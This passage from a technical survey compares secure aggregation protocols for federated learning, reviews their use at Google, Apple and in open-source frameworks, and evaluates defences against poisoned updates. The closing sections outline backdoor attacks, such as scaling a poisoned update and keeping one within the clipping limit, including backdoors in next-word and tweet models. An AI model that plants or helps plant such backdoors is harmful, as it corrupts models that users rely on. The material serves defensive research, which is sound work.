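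Each client uploads its masked update and splits its seed into encrypted shares for the committee. Each committee member adds the shares from clients whose updates arrived and sends the server the total. The server rebuilds the summed seed, expands it once into the combined mask, and subtracts that mask from the sum of the masked updates. If a client drops out before uploading, the remaining masks need no correction. The committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model.

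A malicious server might request the sum of all clients' seeds, then the sum without Anna's, and subtract to get Anna's seed. The counting argument from SecAgg also applies here, because honest committee members answer only once. Suppose $t$ of the $m$ members collude and rebuilding a seed takes $r$ shares. The attack fails if $r > (m+t)/2$. For the protocol to also finish, colluding and missing members together must make up less than a third of the committee.

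OPA's server needs only 0.31 seconds of computation for 1,000 clients. But with 20,000 clients, each uploads 2.36 MB for a vector of 50,000 entries, which would take 0.2 MB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. OPA's matrix also has one row per parameter and, at a standard security setting, 2,048 columns, so it would fill about 33 GB for a model with a million parameters. *DisAgg* leaves OPA out of a test with 1.1 million parameters because OPA needed too much memory.

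Willow, from a team at Google, uses encryption in which both the data and the keys can be added. To encrypt a value $x$ with a small secret key $k$, a client computes

$$c = a k + t e + x$$

where $a$ and $t$ are public and $e$ is a small random number. Let $a = 123$ and $t = 50$, and take three clients with the values 5, 7 and 11. Their keys are 2, 3 and 1, and their random numbers are 1, −1 and 2. They send 301, 326 and 234, which add up to 861. The keys add up to 6, so the server subtracts 123 × 6 = 738 and gets 123. The remainder after dividing by 50 is 23, which is 5 + 7 + 11. Real keys are lists of thousands of numbers, but one short key can encrypt a vector of any length.

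The committee, whose members are called decryptors, supplies the 6. The decryptors create a public key before clients arrive. Each client uses it to encrypt its own key and sends the result with its encrypted update. The server adds up the encrypted keys without being able to read them, and the decryptors decrypt only the total. The benchmarks use 100 decryptors, and each exchanges about 124 KB whether the update has a thousand entries or ten million. Privacy holds as long as a majority of the decryptors are honest, even if almost all the clients collude with the server.

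A dishonest client could exploit the addition by sending the negative of the other clients' encrypted keys. Everything then cancels except the key of the next client to arrive, which the decryptors unknowingly decrypt. To prevent this, each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key it encrypted.

These proofs are Willow's main computational burden. A client needs up to 1.8 seconds to create one, and the server needs up to 0.4 seconds to check it. For 1,000 clients, that adds up to almost seven minutes of processor time on the server, compared with 2.5 seconds in Flamingo. However, the server can check each proof as it arrives and spread the work over any number of machines. The Willow paper estimates that a sum over a million clients with 10 million entries each would cost less than 50 US cents to compute.

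If the server may be malicious, other helpers called verifiers must check that it included each client at most once. Their work grows with the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) replaces these checks with a single proof, smaller than 60 KB, that the server added everything correctly. A verifier can check it in under a second even for 8 million clients. The paper also identifies a gap in Willow's security argument. An attacker must be unable to forge a client's proof even after seeing many honest ones, and ordinary zero-knowledge proofs don't guarantee this.

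Willow doesn't require clients to have registered identities, so they can join at any time. But without registration, a malicious server can easily group a real client with fake ones. The Willow paper suggests differential privacy as a partial remedy. A second organisation or trusted hardware could also take over the committee's role.

### Letting a few clients do the adding

In DisAgg, which comes mainly from researchers at Samsung, each client splits its update into shares instead of masking it. The client encrypts one share for each member of a committee of clients, called Aggregators. The Aggregators add the shares they receive and send the totals to the server, which rebuilds the summed update. LightSecAgg uses the same technique for masks, but in DisAgg only the Aggregators receive shares.

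*DisAgg* reports these times for one round with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters:

| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per client | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Computation per committee member | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Server computation | 211 s | 8.9 s |
| Client traffic | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Whole round, including setup | 298 s | 65 s |

This is a speed-up of 4.6 times. With 10,000 parameters the speed-up was at least threefold, but with 1,000 parameters DisAgg was only 10% faster. The claimed 25-fold speed-up for a million clients and a million parameters was estimated with a timing model rather than measured in an experiment. In that case each Aggregator would download more than 12 GB, compared with 32 MB for a member of OPA's committee. A larger committee could reduce each Aggregator's download to 269 MB, but the speed-up would then be about threefold.

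Slow connections can reverse the result. In a test with 100 clients, 10% of them on 3G, DisAgg was slower than OPA when the server waited for every client. It was faster when the server excluded the 3G clients, but excluding them lowered the model's accuracy by about 1.5% and left out people with poor connections.

DisAgg also changes whom clients have to trust. If enough of the clients acting as Aggregators collude, they can rebuild any client's update without the server's help, which is not possible in SecAgg. The server relays every share in encrypted form, so clients' privacy from the server depends on ordinary encryption. The paper's claim that the protocol is secure even against unlimited computing power therefore applies only to the shares themselves.

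### Comparing the protocols

Ma and colleagues measured the figures below for SecAgg+ and Flamingo. The Willow figures come from Bell-Clark and colleagues. The figures for LightSecAgg, DisAgg and OPA's larger test come from the paper *DisAgg*, and OPA's other figures come from Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou.

| Protocol | Exchanges per round | Client upload | Server computation | Dropouts and collusion | Size of test |
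|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg+ | 6 for all clients | Masked update, keys and shares for about 40 neighbours | 1.4 s | Limits set in advance; 1% dropouts per step in the test | 1,000 clients, 16,000 entries |
| LightSecAgg | 3 for all clients, after a key exchange | Masked update and mask shares, about 3.5 times the update in the example above | Rebuilds one mask; no separate time | $u$ clients must stay, $c$ may collude, $c < u$ | At least 1,000 clients, up to 10,000 entries |
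| Flamingo | 1 for clients, 2 for decryptors | Masked update and about 100 short ciphertexts | 2.5 s | Colluding decryptors plus twice the missing ones: under a third | 1,000 clients, 16,000 entries |
| OPA | 1 for clients, 1 for committee | 2.36 MB for 50,000 entries | 0.31 s for 1,000 clients; 211 s in the larger test | Colluding plus missing committee members: under a third | 100,000 clients, 100,000 entries |
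| Willow | 1 for clients, 2 or 3 for decryptors | 494 KB for 100,000 entries | 0.4 s per client | Any number of clients, under half of decryptors | Separate operations, up to 10 million entries |
| DisAgg | 2 for clients, 1 more for Aggregators | About 350 KB for 10,000 entries | 8.9 s | 10% dropouts and 10% collusion; under a third of Aggregators | 100,000 clients, 100,000 entries |

These times can't be used to rank the protocols because they were measured in different ways. Ma and colleagues ran their clients in a simulator built for financial markets, with artificial network delays. They also let SecAgg+ skip some waiting, which made it faster but possibly insecure. DisAgg's computing times come from server-grade processors, and its communication times are estimates based on typical bandwidths. Willow's benchmarks time individual operations and leave out the network.

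The security levels differ too. Much of Willow's server time goes into proofs that protect against malicious clients, while DisAgg assumes a server that follows the rules. The papers also count rounds differently. Ma and colleagues count an exchange between clients and server as one step, which gives their version of SecAgg+ six steps. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou count each one-way message, so they give the same version 10 rounds. DisAgg's count includes a key exchange that OPA assumes has already happened.

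### The least that clients can send

Yi and colleagues' lower limit on uploads, which is the size of the sum, also applies to protocols that tolerate dropouts, because those protocols must also work when nobody drops out. For 1,000 clients with 16-bit values, the limit is 26 bits per value. Willow uses about 27 for long vectors, so a better protocol could hardly reduce that traffic without compressing the updates. DisAgg's upload in the table is about 280 bits per value, which leaves much more room for improvement.

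Other theorists study networks in which relays add up the updates from groups of clients and pass the totals to the server. *DisAgg* cites *Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Cyclic User Association* (2025) as an example, noting that its scheme protects privacy even against an attacker with unlimited computing power but doesn't specify what happens when clients drop out. Such results show what is possible in principle, but a phone system can't use the schemes as they stand.

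### Matching a protocol to a system

For a handful of institutions, plain SecAgg is usually enough. With 17 clients or fewer, the $4\log_2 n$ rule makes every client a neighbour of every other, so SecAgg+ saves nothing. In a group of ten hospitals, each generates only nine pairwise masks. If a larger group of known, reliable clients trains for hundreds of rounds, Flamingo's setup becomes worthwhile.

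With hundreds or thousands of phones, the size of the model matters most. For the keyboard example, the published figures suggest roughly the following, if costs grow in proportion to the model:

- With SecAgg+, a phone uploads a little over 23 MB and computes for a few seconds.
- With Willow, it uploads about 24 MB and computes for about two seconds. The server needs about 45 minutes of processor time for the proofs.
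- With OPA, it computes for about half an hour, based on the times in DisAgg's test.
- With DisAgg, it uploads about 225 MB, and each Aggregator downloads almost 7 GB, if the committee has 220 members.

SecAgg+ and Willow are therefore the realistic choices for models with millions of parameters. OPA and DisAgg suit models with up to about 100,000 parameters. DisAgg makes sense if server computation is the bottleneck and the Aggregators have fast, unmetered connections.

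High dropout rates favour protocols that need only one message from each client. SecAgg+ can cope with the 6% to 10% that Google reported, but at 30%, a client with 40 neighbours would lose 12 on average, and a threshold of 30 shares would fail almost every time. The designers would have to lower the threshold, which makes collusion easier, or add neighbours, which increases the computation. In OPA and Willow, a phone that drops out before uploading is left out of the sum. LightSecAgg also handles many dropouts with little server computation, but its clients have to stay for the recovery step.

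One-message protocols still need a committee that stays online. An operator that has to recruit the committee from the same unreliable phones should invite more members than it needs and test how many answer. It also has to show clients that it didn't choose the committee itself, for example by using a public source of randomness to draw the members.

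## Checking which deployed systems use it and why others do not

Researchers often cite overhead to explain why real systems lack secure aggregation. For example, *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues, 2024) attributes the limited availability of secure aggregation in federated learning software to "computational and communication bottlenecks". Operators' published accounts of their own systems only partly support this explanation.

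No public census of federated learning systems exists, so nobody can say what share of production systems use secure aggregation, or whether most omit it. Most of the evidence comes from papers by Google, Apple and Meta, and from the documentation of a few open-source frameworks. A bank or hospital that trains a model with two partners may never describe its system in public. Papers about a model can also leave out parts of the infrastructure, so a paper that does not mention secure aggregation is weak evidence that the system lacks it.

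### Google

Google has described its use of secure aggregation in more detail than any other company. In 2019 Bonawitz and colleagues presented it as an optional step at the end of a training round, so engineers can run a task with or without it. Their introduction is easy to misread because they write there, without qualification, that secure aggregation makes individual updates "uninspectable". They make clear that it is optional only later, when they describe the protocol.

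By early 2023, Google's keyboard team had trained three kinds of model with secure aggregation, according to Zhang and colleagues. They were a classifier with about 1,000 parameters that decides when to trigger a correction as the user types, a model with 1.3 million parameters that decides when to autocorrect, and language models with about 3 million parameters. The team launched the smallest model first, for English users, and saw no change in quality. That model was an easy place to start because each mask has only about 1,000 entries.

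The language model launched in June 2023, the first to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, predicts the next word for people typing in US English. In the same year, Xu and colleagues reported on more than twenty keyboard language models with differential privacy. Google had trained two of them with secure aggregation as well, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain. Both languages also had a model trained without it:

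| Model | Secure aggregation | Training rounds | Privacy loss ρ | Change in share of suggestions picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain) | No | 1,900 | 0.35 | +0.29% |
| Spanish (Spain) | Yes | 1,750 | 0.52 | +0.32% |
| US English | No | 2,800 | 1.31 | −0.39% |
| US English | Yes | 1,360 | 0.25 | −0.30% |

Here ρ is another measure of differential privacy, where a smaller value means a stronger guarantee. The last column compares each model with the one it replaced. Secure aggregation didn't make the models worse. It doesn't explain the smaller ρ for US English, because Google had also improved the pre-training and let each phone take part less often. Xu and colleagues suspect that the runs with secure aggregation needed fewer rounds because more phones took part in each round.

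The two papers disagree on where noise was added. Zhang and colleagues state that phones in the US English run added a little noise of their own. Xu and colleagues give the same ρ for what appears to be the same model, but describe only noise added by the server.

Google now requires differential privacy for every new keyboard language model. It has not announced a similar rule for secure aggregation, which reviewers require only where they consider it appropriate. However, Xu and colleagues advise engineers that they can use secure aggregation in all their training runs.

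Outside the keyboard, the clearest case of secure aggregation in use is Smart Text Selection on Android. In 2024 Daly and colleagues listed several other Google features trained with federated learning, including voice keyword detection and suggested replies in Android Messages, but they mention secure aggregation only for the keyboard's language models and for text selection. More than thirty keyboard models had differential privacy by then, but they don't report how many also used secure aggregation. The figure of two out of more than twenty therefore covers only one type of model in one product in 2023, not Google as a whole.

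*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) reports that Google had deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale. It also announces a third, a one-message protocol that works much like Willow. Google is introducing this protocol for statistics rather than training, first in SafetyCore, an Android service that warns people about unwanted content. SafetyCore's developers want to know how often its classifiers are right. For training models, Google has turned to trusted hardware, which a later section covers.

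### How Google protects updates that its server can see

Without secure aggregation, a phone still encrypts its connection to Google, but the server decrypts the update when it arrives. Google then relies on limiting how long it keeps the update and who can access it.

The server adds updates together in memory and writes nothing about a round to permanent storage until it has combined them all, so an intruder who steals the stored data finds no individual updates. A separate team runs the service, and the keyboard's engineers see only the combined model after each round. Access lists and restricted accounts keep other staff out, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval (multi-party authorisation). The service also discards each phone's network address before aggregating the updates.

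Google also controls the code. The server accepts a training task only if engineers built it from peer-reviewed code and it passed tests in simulation. Reviewers check that the task meets the minimum cohort size, and each new use of federated learning in the keyboard goes through a privacy review.

These measures work well against a curious employee or a thief who copies a database. They are weaker against someone who can read the memory of a running server. SecAgg protects against that attacker, but not one who can change the server's code. At Google, it therefore adds protection beyond access controls only against a fairly narrow range of attacks.

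The bigger difference is in what outsiders can check. Users can't inspect Google's access lists or watch its code reviews, and Daly and colleagues concede that current systems give outsiders few ways to verify what a server does. Secure aggregation helps somewhat, because part of the protection runs on the phone.

### Apple

Apple built a different kind of system, described by Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. Each device downloads a list of tasks, picks one at random from those that suit it, and reports back when it has finished. The server doesn't need a group of devices to be connected at the same time, which SecAgg does. An update passes through these steps:

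1. The device adds noise to its update, using a relaxed form of local differential privacy.
2. It encrypts the update with a public key that belongs to a single training round.
3. The server removes network addresses and other identifiers, and stores the encrypted update in a database.
4. Once enough updates have arrived, an aggregation service receives them in random order, decrypts them in memory and averages them. It keeps the private key only for a short time.
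5. The server adds more noise to the new model before Apple's engineers can use it.

Someone who steals the database gets only encrypted updates. Someone inside the aggregation service can read every update, although the noise added by the phone obscures it and the random order makes it harder to link to a person. The strength of this protection depends on the amount of noise, which Paulik and colleagues don't specify.

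Apple comes closer than any other operator without SecAgg to naming overhead as the reason for not using it. Its paper compares its system with Google's and notes that SecAgg's overhead grows quadratically and limits cohorts to hundreds of devices. But Apple presents this as a drawback of Google's approach and doesn't state that it decided Apple's own design. Apple also cites Google's finding rather than its own measurement, although SecAgg+ had largely removed the quadratic growth a year before Apple's paper.

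The system's history suggests another explanation. Apple originally built it to evaluate and tune features such as speech recognition, for which each device returned only a few numbers. Storing each device's results separately seemed an acceptable risk. When Apple later added neural network training, devices already reported whenever they were ready, so SecAgg would have required a new way of scheduling them.

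Apple's researchers have since worked on reducing how much the server must be trusted. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) proposes a way to add up contributions from many devices. According to Apple, the design combines anonymous, authenticated reporting with additive secret-sharing, which splits each contribution into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Publishing the design doesn't show that Apple uses it in its products.

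*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later deployment, a model that chooses which app should handle a request to Apple's voice assistant. Devices add noise to their updates and encrypt them, and the server combines them. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6% less often. The paper doesn't mention secure aggregation, so it doesn't show whether Apple used it.

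Their simulations show that such a model needs a large cohort. With 10,000 devices per round, accuracy was 85.2%, almost the same as the 85.6% for a model trained on the same data in one place. With 1,000 devices per round, it dropped to 83%. With cohorts as large as 10,000, Apple would have had to split them into groups to use the original SecAgg, or choose a newer protocol.

### What frameworks offer hospitals and banks

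Hospitals and banks can build on existing software instead of writing their own protocol. Four common frameworks offer some form of secure aggregation, but with different restrictions:

| Framework | Method | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | SecAgg and SecAgg+ | Assumes an honest-but-curious server |
| NVIDIA FLARE | The server adds encrypted updates, and clients decrypt the total | All clients share one secret key |
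| OpenFL | Trusted hardware, and more recently a software protocol | The software protocol needs every participant to finish |
| Fed-BioMed | Two protocols for small groups | Less tolerant of dropouts than Flower |

Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* presents SecAgg as a special case of SecAgg+, and Flower's developers plan to add more protocols. In May 2024, Flower still labelled its SecAgg+ example experimental, which may have discouraged cautious hospitals from relying on it.

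NVIDIA FLARE uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up clients' updates without being able to read them. This takes only one exchange of messages and still works if clients drop out. But all clients hold the same secret key, so one dishonest client could give it to the server, which could then read every client's updates. Taiello and colleagues therefore consider its protection weaker than that of most secure aggregation protocols.

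Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In 2024 Taiello and colleagues listed OpenFL as requiring special hardware, but OpenFL's *Secure Aggregation* now explains how to turn on a software version by changing one line in the experiment's settings. This version works only if the server waits for all participants, so a hospital that loses its connection can hold up the round. The developers have not yet assessed what happens if the server or a participant restarts partway through.

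Fed-BioMed, a framework for medical research, has a faster protocol with a similar limitation. Low Overhead Masking saves time by leaving out SecAgg's private masks, secret sharing and unmasking stage. It uses only pairwise masks, and each pair of institutions derives new ones every round from a long-term secret, as in Flamingo. If an institution drops out after the others have computed their masks, the others have to repeat the round without it.

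The other protocol, Joye–Libert, gives each institution a secret key and gives the server the sum of all the keys. The server can use this sum to unmask the total but not any individual update. Joye–Libert is slower because it replaces simple additions with exponentiations of very large numbers.

Institutions also have protections that phone systems lack. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, guidance from the government's technology agency, recommends giving each participant a separate digital certificate, logging who takes part in training, and planning how to revoke certificates and remove participants. These measures keep strangers out and make members accountable, but they don't stop the coordinator from reading the updates it receives, so the guidance covers secure aggregation as a separate control.

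None of this shows how many institutions turn on secure aggregation, but at least one large project, the drug company consortium mentioned earlier, did. It combined secure aggregation with legal agreements, so institutions don't necessarily have to choose between contracts and cryptography.

### Measured overhead in small groups

Overhead does not seem to be what keeps small groups of institutions from using secure aggregation. Taiello and colleagues measured both Fed-BioMed protocols on four medical datasets, including heart disease records from four hospitals and brain scans from three. When institutions trained on ordinary processors, the faster protocol took less than 1% of their computing time. Model accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy reached without protection.

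Encryption took a much larger share of the computing time, about 40%, for a prostate-scan model with 7.4 million parameters that trained on a graphics processor. It added about two thirds to the time for training alone. The percentage is high mainly because the training was so fast. Encryption took less than 10 seconds per round, a delay few hospitals would notice.

The 2026 study of brain recordings, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, seems at first to contradict this. It simulated groups of up to 70 institutions in Flower, with a model of 60,034 parameters. Averaged over 100 rounds, the times per round were:

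| Clients | Round without secure aggregation | Round with a SecAgg+ variant | Server's protocol computation, SecAgg+ variant | Server's protocol computation, original SecAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 s | 98 s | 0.03 s | 0.05 s |
| 40 | 103 s | 160 s | 0.18 s | 1.7 s |
| 70 | 180 s | 279 s | 0.40 s | 8.0 s |

Rounds took about 55% longer with secure aggregation at every group size, but the cryptographic computation accounts for very little of the increase. With 10 clients, a round took 35 seconds longer, while the server spent 0.03 seconds on the protocol and each client about 0.01 seconds. The protocol's messages also added too little traffic to explain the delay, at only 2.5 MB per round for the whole group.

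The extra message exchanges probably caused some of the delay. But the clients' training time also rose by a third or more. Masking shouldn't affect training, so something other than the protocol may have differed between the runs. The whole simulation ran on one computer without deliberate dropouts, and the 70-client test ran only once, so the 55% figure is a poor forecast for real hospitals.

Two comparisons within the study are more reliable. The original SecAgg's server computation increased 150-fold as the group grew from 10 to 70 clients, so the choice of protocol matters even for a few dozen institutions. Rounds with protection against a malicious server took less than 1% longer than rounds with the basic SecAgg+ variant.

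### The reasons operators give

Operators have given several reasons for limiting their use of secure aggregation or designing systems without it, and researchers have inferred others.

| Reason | What operators have stated | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and traffic | Google: the server's work limited a sum to hundreds of phones (2019), and training was slower (2023). Apple cited Google's limit (2021). | That operators left it out mainly for this reason |
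| Phones must stay online through several exchanges | Google: this limited widespread use (2026) | How many systems omitted it for this reason |
| The released model needed protection first | Google, for its keyboard language models (2023) | That other companies set the same priority |
| Other controls already protect the server | Google, as part of the same decision (2023) | That hospitals and banks rely on contracts instead |

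Secure aggregation's added computation and traffic are well documented, but the claim that operators omit it because of this overhead is mostly inference. Taiello and colleagues, who make this argument about frameworks, didn't survey operators. They also mention an obstacle that has more to do with development work than computation: secure aggregation adds new phases of communication and so changes how the whole framework operates.

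Google's experience also suggests that computation is not the only reason systems go without secure aggregation. By 2023 Google had a protocol that needed far less computation, yet it still trained only two of its reported keyboard language models with secure aggregation. Large cohorts remained a difficulty. Xu and colleagues wanted 6,500 phones per round for differential privacy, but found that this was "challenging for SecAgg in practice" and required a different system configuration.

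In 2026 Gascón and Raykova identified a more specific problem: the need for devices to stay online through several exchanges had limited the widespread use of secure aggregation. This is a kind of communication overhead, but it comes from the number and duration of the exchanges rather than the amount of data, so faster processors or better compression wouldn't solve it. Gascón and Raykova had a reason to emphasise this problem, since they were announcing a protocol that removes it. But Meta's choice of trusted hardware, which let phones report at any time, supports their explanation, as do the difficulties with synchronised rounds that Daly and colleagues describe.

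Google's keyboard team gave differential privacy priority over secure aggregation for a reason that had little to do with overhead. Zhang and colleagues explain that far more people can attack a released model than can attack the server, which strict controls already guarded. The team was deciding which protection to put first and planned to combine both in more models, so its choice isn't evidence that Google considered secure aggregation unnecessary.

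Most of these reasons don't apply to a consortium of ten hospitals. Their computers can stay online for a whole round, and the cryptographic work took seconds per round or less in the benchmarks. If such a group doesn't use secure aggregation, overhead is a less likely reason than trust in the coordinator or reluctance to set up and maintain the protocol. The members should ask whether their contracts and access controls justify that trust.

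## Limiting poisoned updates when the server can see them

A server that sees every update can measure each one, compare it with the others and leave it out of the average if it looks wrong. It can also try the update on its own test data, or check whether a client behaves consistently from one round to the next. The simplest defence limits the magnitude of each update. This works as well as far more elaborate checks against some attacks, though there are others that none of these defences stops reliably.

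### Clipping long updates

With plain averaging, one client can replace the whole model with its own. In the attack from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the attacker trains a backdoor into its copy of the model, subtracts the current model, multiplies the difference by the number of clients in the cohort, and sends the result as its update. The server divides by the same number when it averages, so the new model is almost exactly the attacker's copy. This works best late in training, when honest updates are small.

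Norm clipping prevents it. The server replaces each update $r$ with

$$r \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert r \rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $\tau$ is the limit. With $\tau = 1$, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update no longer than $\tau$ passes unchanged.

Suppose there are 1,000 clients, the clipping threshold $\tau$ is 1, and an attacker sends an update of length 1,000. Without clipping, the update moves the average by 1,000 / 1,000 = 1. With clipping, the server first shrinks the update to length 1, so it moves the average by 0.001.

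In this example, every client counts equally. If the server weights clients by their number of training examples, it must also cap that number. Otherwise an attacker can claim to have a million examples and regain the influence it lost.

The cap applies to each round separately. If a fraction $f$ of the cohort is malicious in each of $T$ rounds, and the server adds the full average to the model each time, the attackers can together move the model by at most

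$$T f \tau$$

If the server clips each update to length $\tau$ and averages them equally, one attacker among 1,000 clients can move the global model by up to $5\tau$ in 5,000 rounds. An attacker who knows the limit will send updates as large as it allows. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for the longest harmful update that clipping leaves unchanged.

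### Choosing the limit

A good limit on the length of an update is slightly above the length of a typical honest one. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), an early Google study, tested such limits on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker, who knew the limit and kept its updates within it, took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy on the main task. A limit of 5 did not stop it unless the server also added noise.

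These numbers don't apply to other models, because an update's length depends on the number of parameters and on how the clients train. Published tests use limits from 0.1, in *DOPA* (2025), to 15, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Sun and colleagues gave no method for finding the right limit.

The lengths of honest updates also change during training. In *FTA* (2023), they fluctuated so much at the start that a fixed limit was hard to set. The server therefore calculated a new limit each round by dropping the longest and shortest updates and averaging the lengths of the rest. FLAME, a defence that Yang and colleagues attack, uses the median length. Both methods keep an attacker from raising the limit with one huge update. If five updates have lengths of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1,000, their average length is about 201, which would be useless as a limit, but the median and the average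 without the longest and shortest are both 1.2.

A limit of 1.2 also shortens the honest update of length 1.4. Setting the limit at the median length shortens up to half of the updates, so the model learns less from clients whose unusual data produces long updates. Even tighter limits can reduce accuracy for everyone. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) reports that tightening the limit weakened the backdoor only when it also worsened normal performance. Loosening the limit helps the attackers, and doubling $\tau$ doubles how far they can move the model.

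The clipping used in differential privacy gives the same protection, but engineers choose its limit to balance noise against accuracy, so the limit may be looser than a defence against poisoning requires.

### Why a little noise helps

A backdoor can depend on small, precise changes to parameters that honest clients rarely touch. Noise disrupts these changes, and honest training doesn't restore them. Noise also harms the main task, but honest training repairs that harm because many clients correct the model in every round. The server can therefore weaken a backdoor with much less noise than differential privacy needs for a meaningful guarantee.

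The benefit varied across the experiments in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), which repeated the Google experiments and extended them to text. In one task, a limit of 5 with noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 16% and hardly affected the main task. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time. Adding noise lowered two of those rates only from about 62% to 57% and from about 60% to 55%, while the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 20% to 17%.

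Noise can also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. In *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), stronger noise reduced accuracy more on a rare kind of aeroplane picture than on ordinary ones.

### Medians, trimmed means and Multi-Krum

Other defences replace the average with a rule that outliers can't easily sway. If five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 for one parameter, the average is 10.16. The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter's middle value, which here is 0.2. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.23. To guard against $m$ attackers, the server drops $m$ values at each end.

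Multi-Krum compares whole updates. The server adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, using a number of neighbours that depends on how many attackers it expects. It selects the update with the smallest total, then repeats the process with the remaining updates until it has selected enough, and averages those.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared these rules on an image classifier with 1,000 clients and no attackers:

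| Rule | What the server needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Only the sum | 86.6% |
| Clipping | The length of each update | 86.6% |
| Median | Every client's value for every parameter | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | The same, and the expected number of attackers | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | The distance between every two updates, and the expected number of attackers | 86.2% |

Clipping is the only one of these defences that treats each update on its own, so a client could also clip its update before masking it.

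Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the other rules are too resource-intensive for production. In the keyboard example, with 6,500 phones and 6.4 million parameters, a server that held all the updates at four bytes per parameter would need about 166 GB of memory. With clipping, it only needs to keep a running total of 26 MB. Multi-Krum would also compare 21 million pairs of updates. A modern data centre could handle this, so resource use alone seems a weak reason to reject these rules.

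A more serious problem is that they discard information from honest phones. Suppose 10% of the phones in a cohort type a certain word, and only those phones change the parameter for it. The median change is zero, so the model never learns the word.

Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect with Krum, which selects only one update and is the original version of Multi-Krum. They gave an attacker and ten honest clients pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which appeared nowhere else in the training data. The honest clients labelled the pictures correctly, but Krum never selected any of their updates. Multi-Krum occasionally did, when several of these clients were in the same round.

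As of 2022, deployed systems used only plain averaging, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), Zhang, Panda and colleagues write that defences that inspect individual updates are absent because they are incompatible with secure aggregation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Google trained most of its reported keyboard models without secure aggregation, and Apple's aggregation service could read every update.

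### Attacks that make the whole model worse

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, make the strongest case for simple defences. They studied only untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs, and excluded backdoors.

"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." objects that earlier studies assumed attackers control 20% to 50% of clients. For a keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.01% realistic for attackers who break into phones and send whatever updates they like, and 0.1% for attackers who can only feed phones bad data. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at an estimated $25 per device. The attacker would still have to hide them and keep its software up to date.

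With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. It fell from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records and from 86.6% to 82.9% on small photographs. These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its evaluation section reports a FEMNIST loss of only about 2 points, from 82.3%. With clipping, trimmed means or Multi-Krum, the loss was under 1 point in most settings even when attackers controlled 1% of clients.

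They conclude from the plain-averaging results that production systems are robust even without a defence, but this conclusion depends on small cohorts. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% attackers, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. With 6,500 clients, almost half of all rounds do, and a single unclipped update can be large enough to destroy the model. They also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, so the score may barely reflect damage late in training. Google's keyboard models would therefore need clipping even if only 0.01% of clients were attackers.

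Clipping also did slightly worse than the other defences over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients attacking. It lost just under 5 points of accuracy, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. When 10% of clients were attackers, however, the trimmed mean did worse than clipping on FEMNIST.

### Backdoors that fit within the limit

Backdoors are harder to stop because they need to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so those clients' training does little to correct the error. In one attack, the model learned to label Southwest planes as trucks. In another, it learned to treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

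The attacker was one of ten clients in one round out of ten. While training its poisoned model, it repeatedly pulled the parameters back to within a fixed distance of the current model, so that clipping would hardly affect its update. With limits of 2 for images and 1.5 for tweets, the backdoor still succeeded, and it also got past Krum and Multi-Krum. When the attacker could only change its training data, the backdoor still got past clipping, but Krum and Multi-Krum blocked it on images. Comparing updates can therefore stop some attacks that clipping misses, but Krum and Multi-Krum also rejected honest clients with unusual pictures.

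In further tests, attackers controlled 0.5% to 5% of all clients. Smaller groups took longer but still planted the backdoor eventually. Wang and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that if slightly altered inputs can fool a model, a backdoor for those inputs exists. The smaller the alteration, the smaller the change to the model that creates the backdoor can be. This suggests no limit loose enough for useful training will rule out every backdoor.

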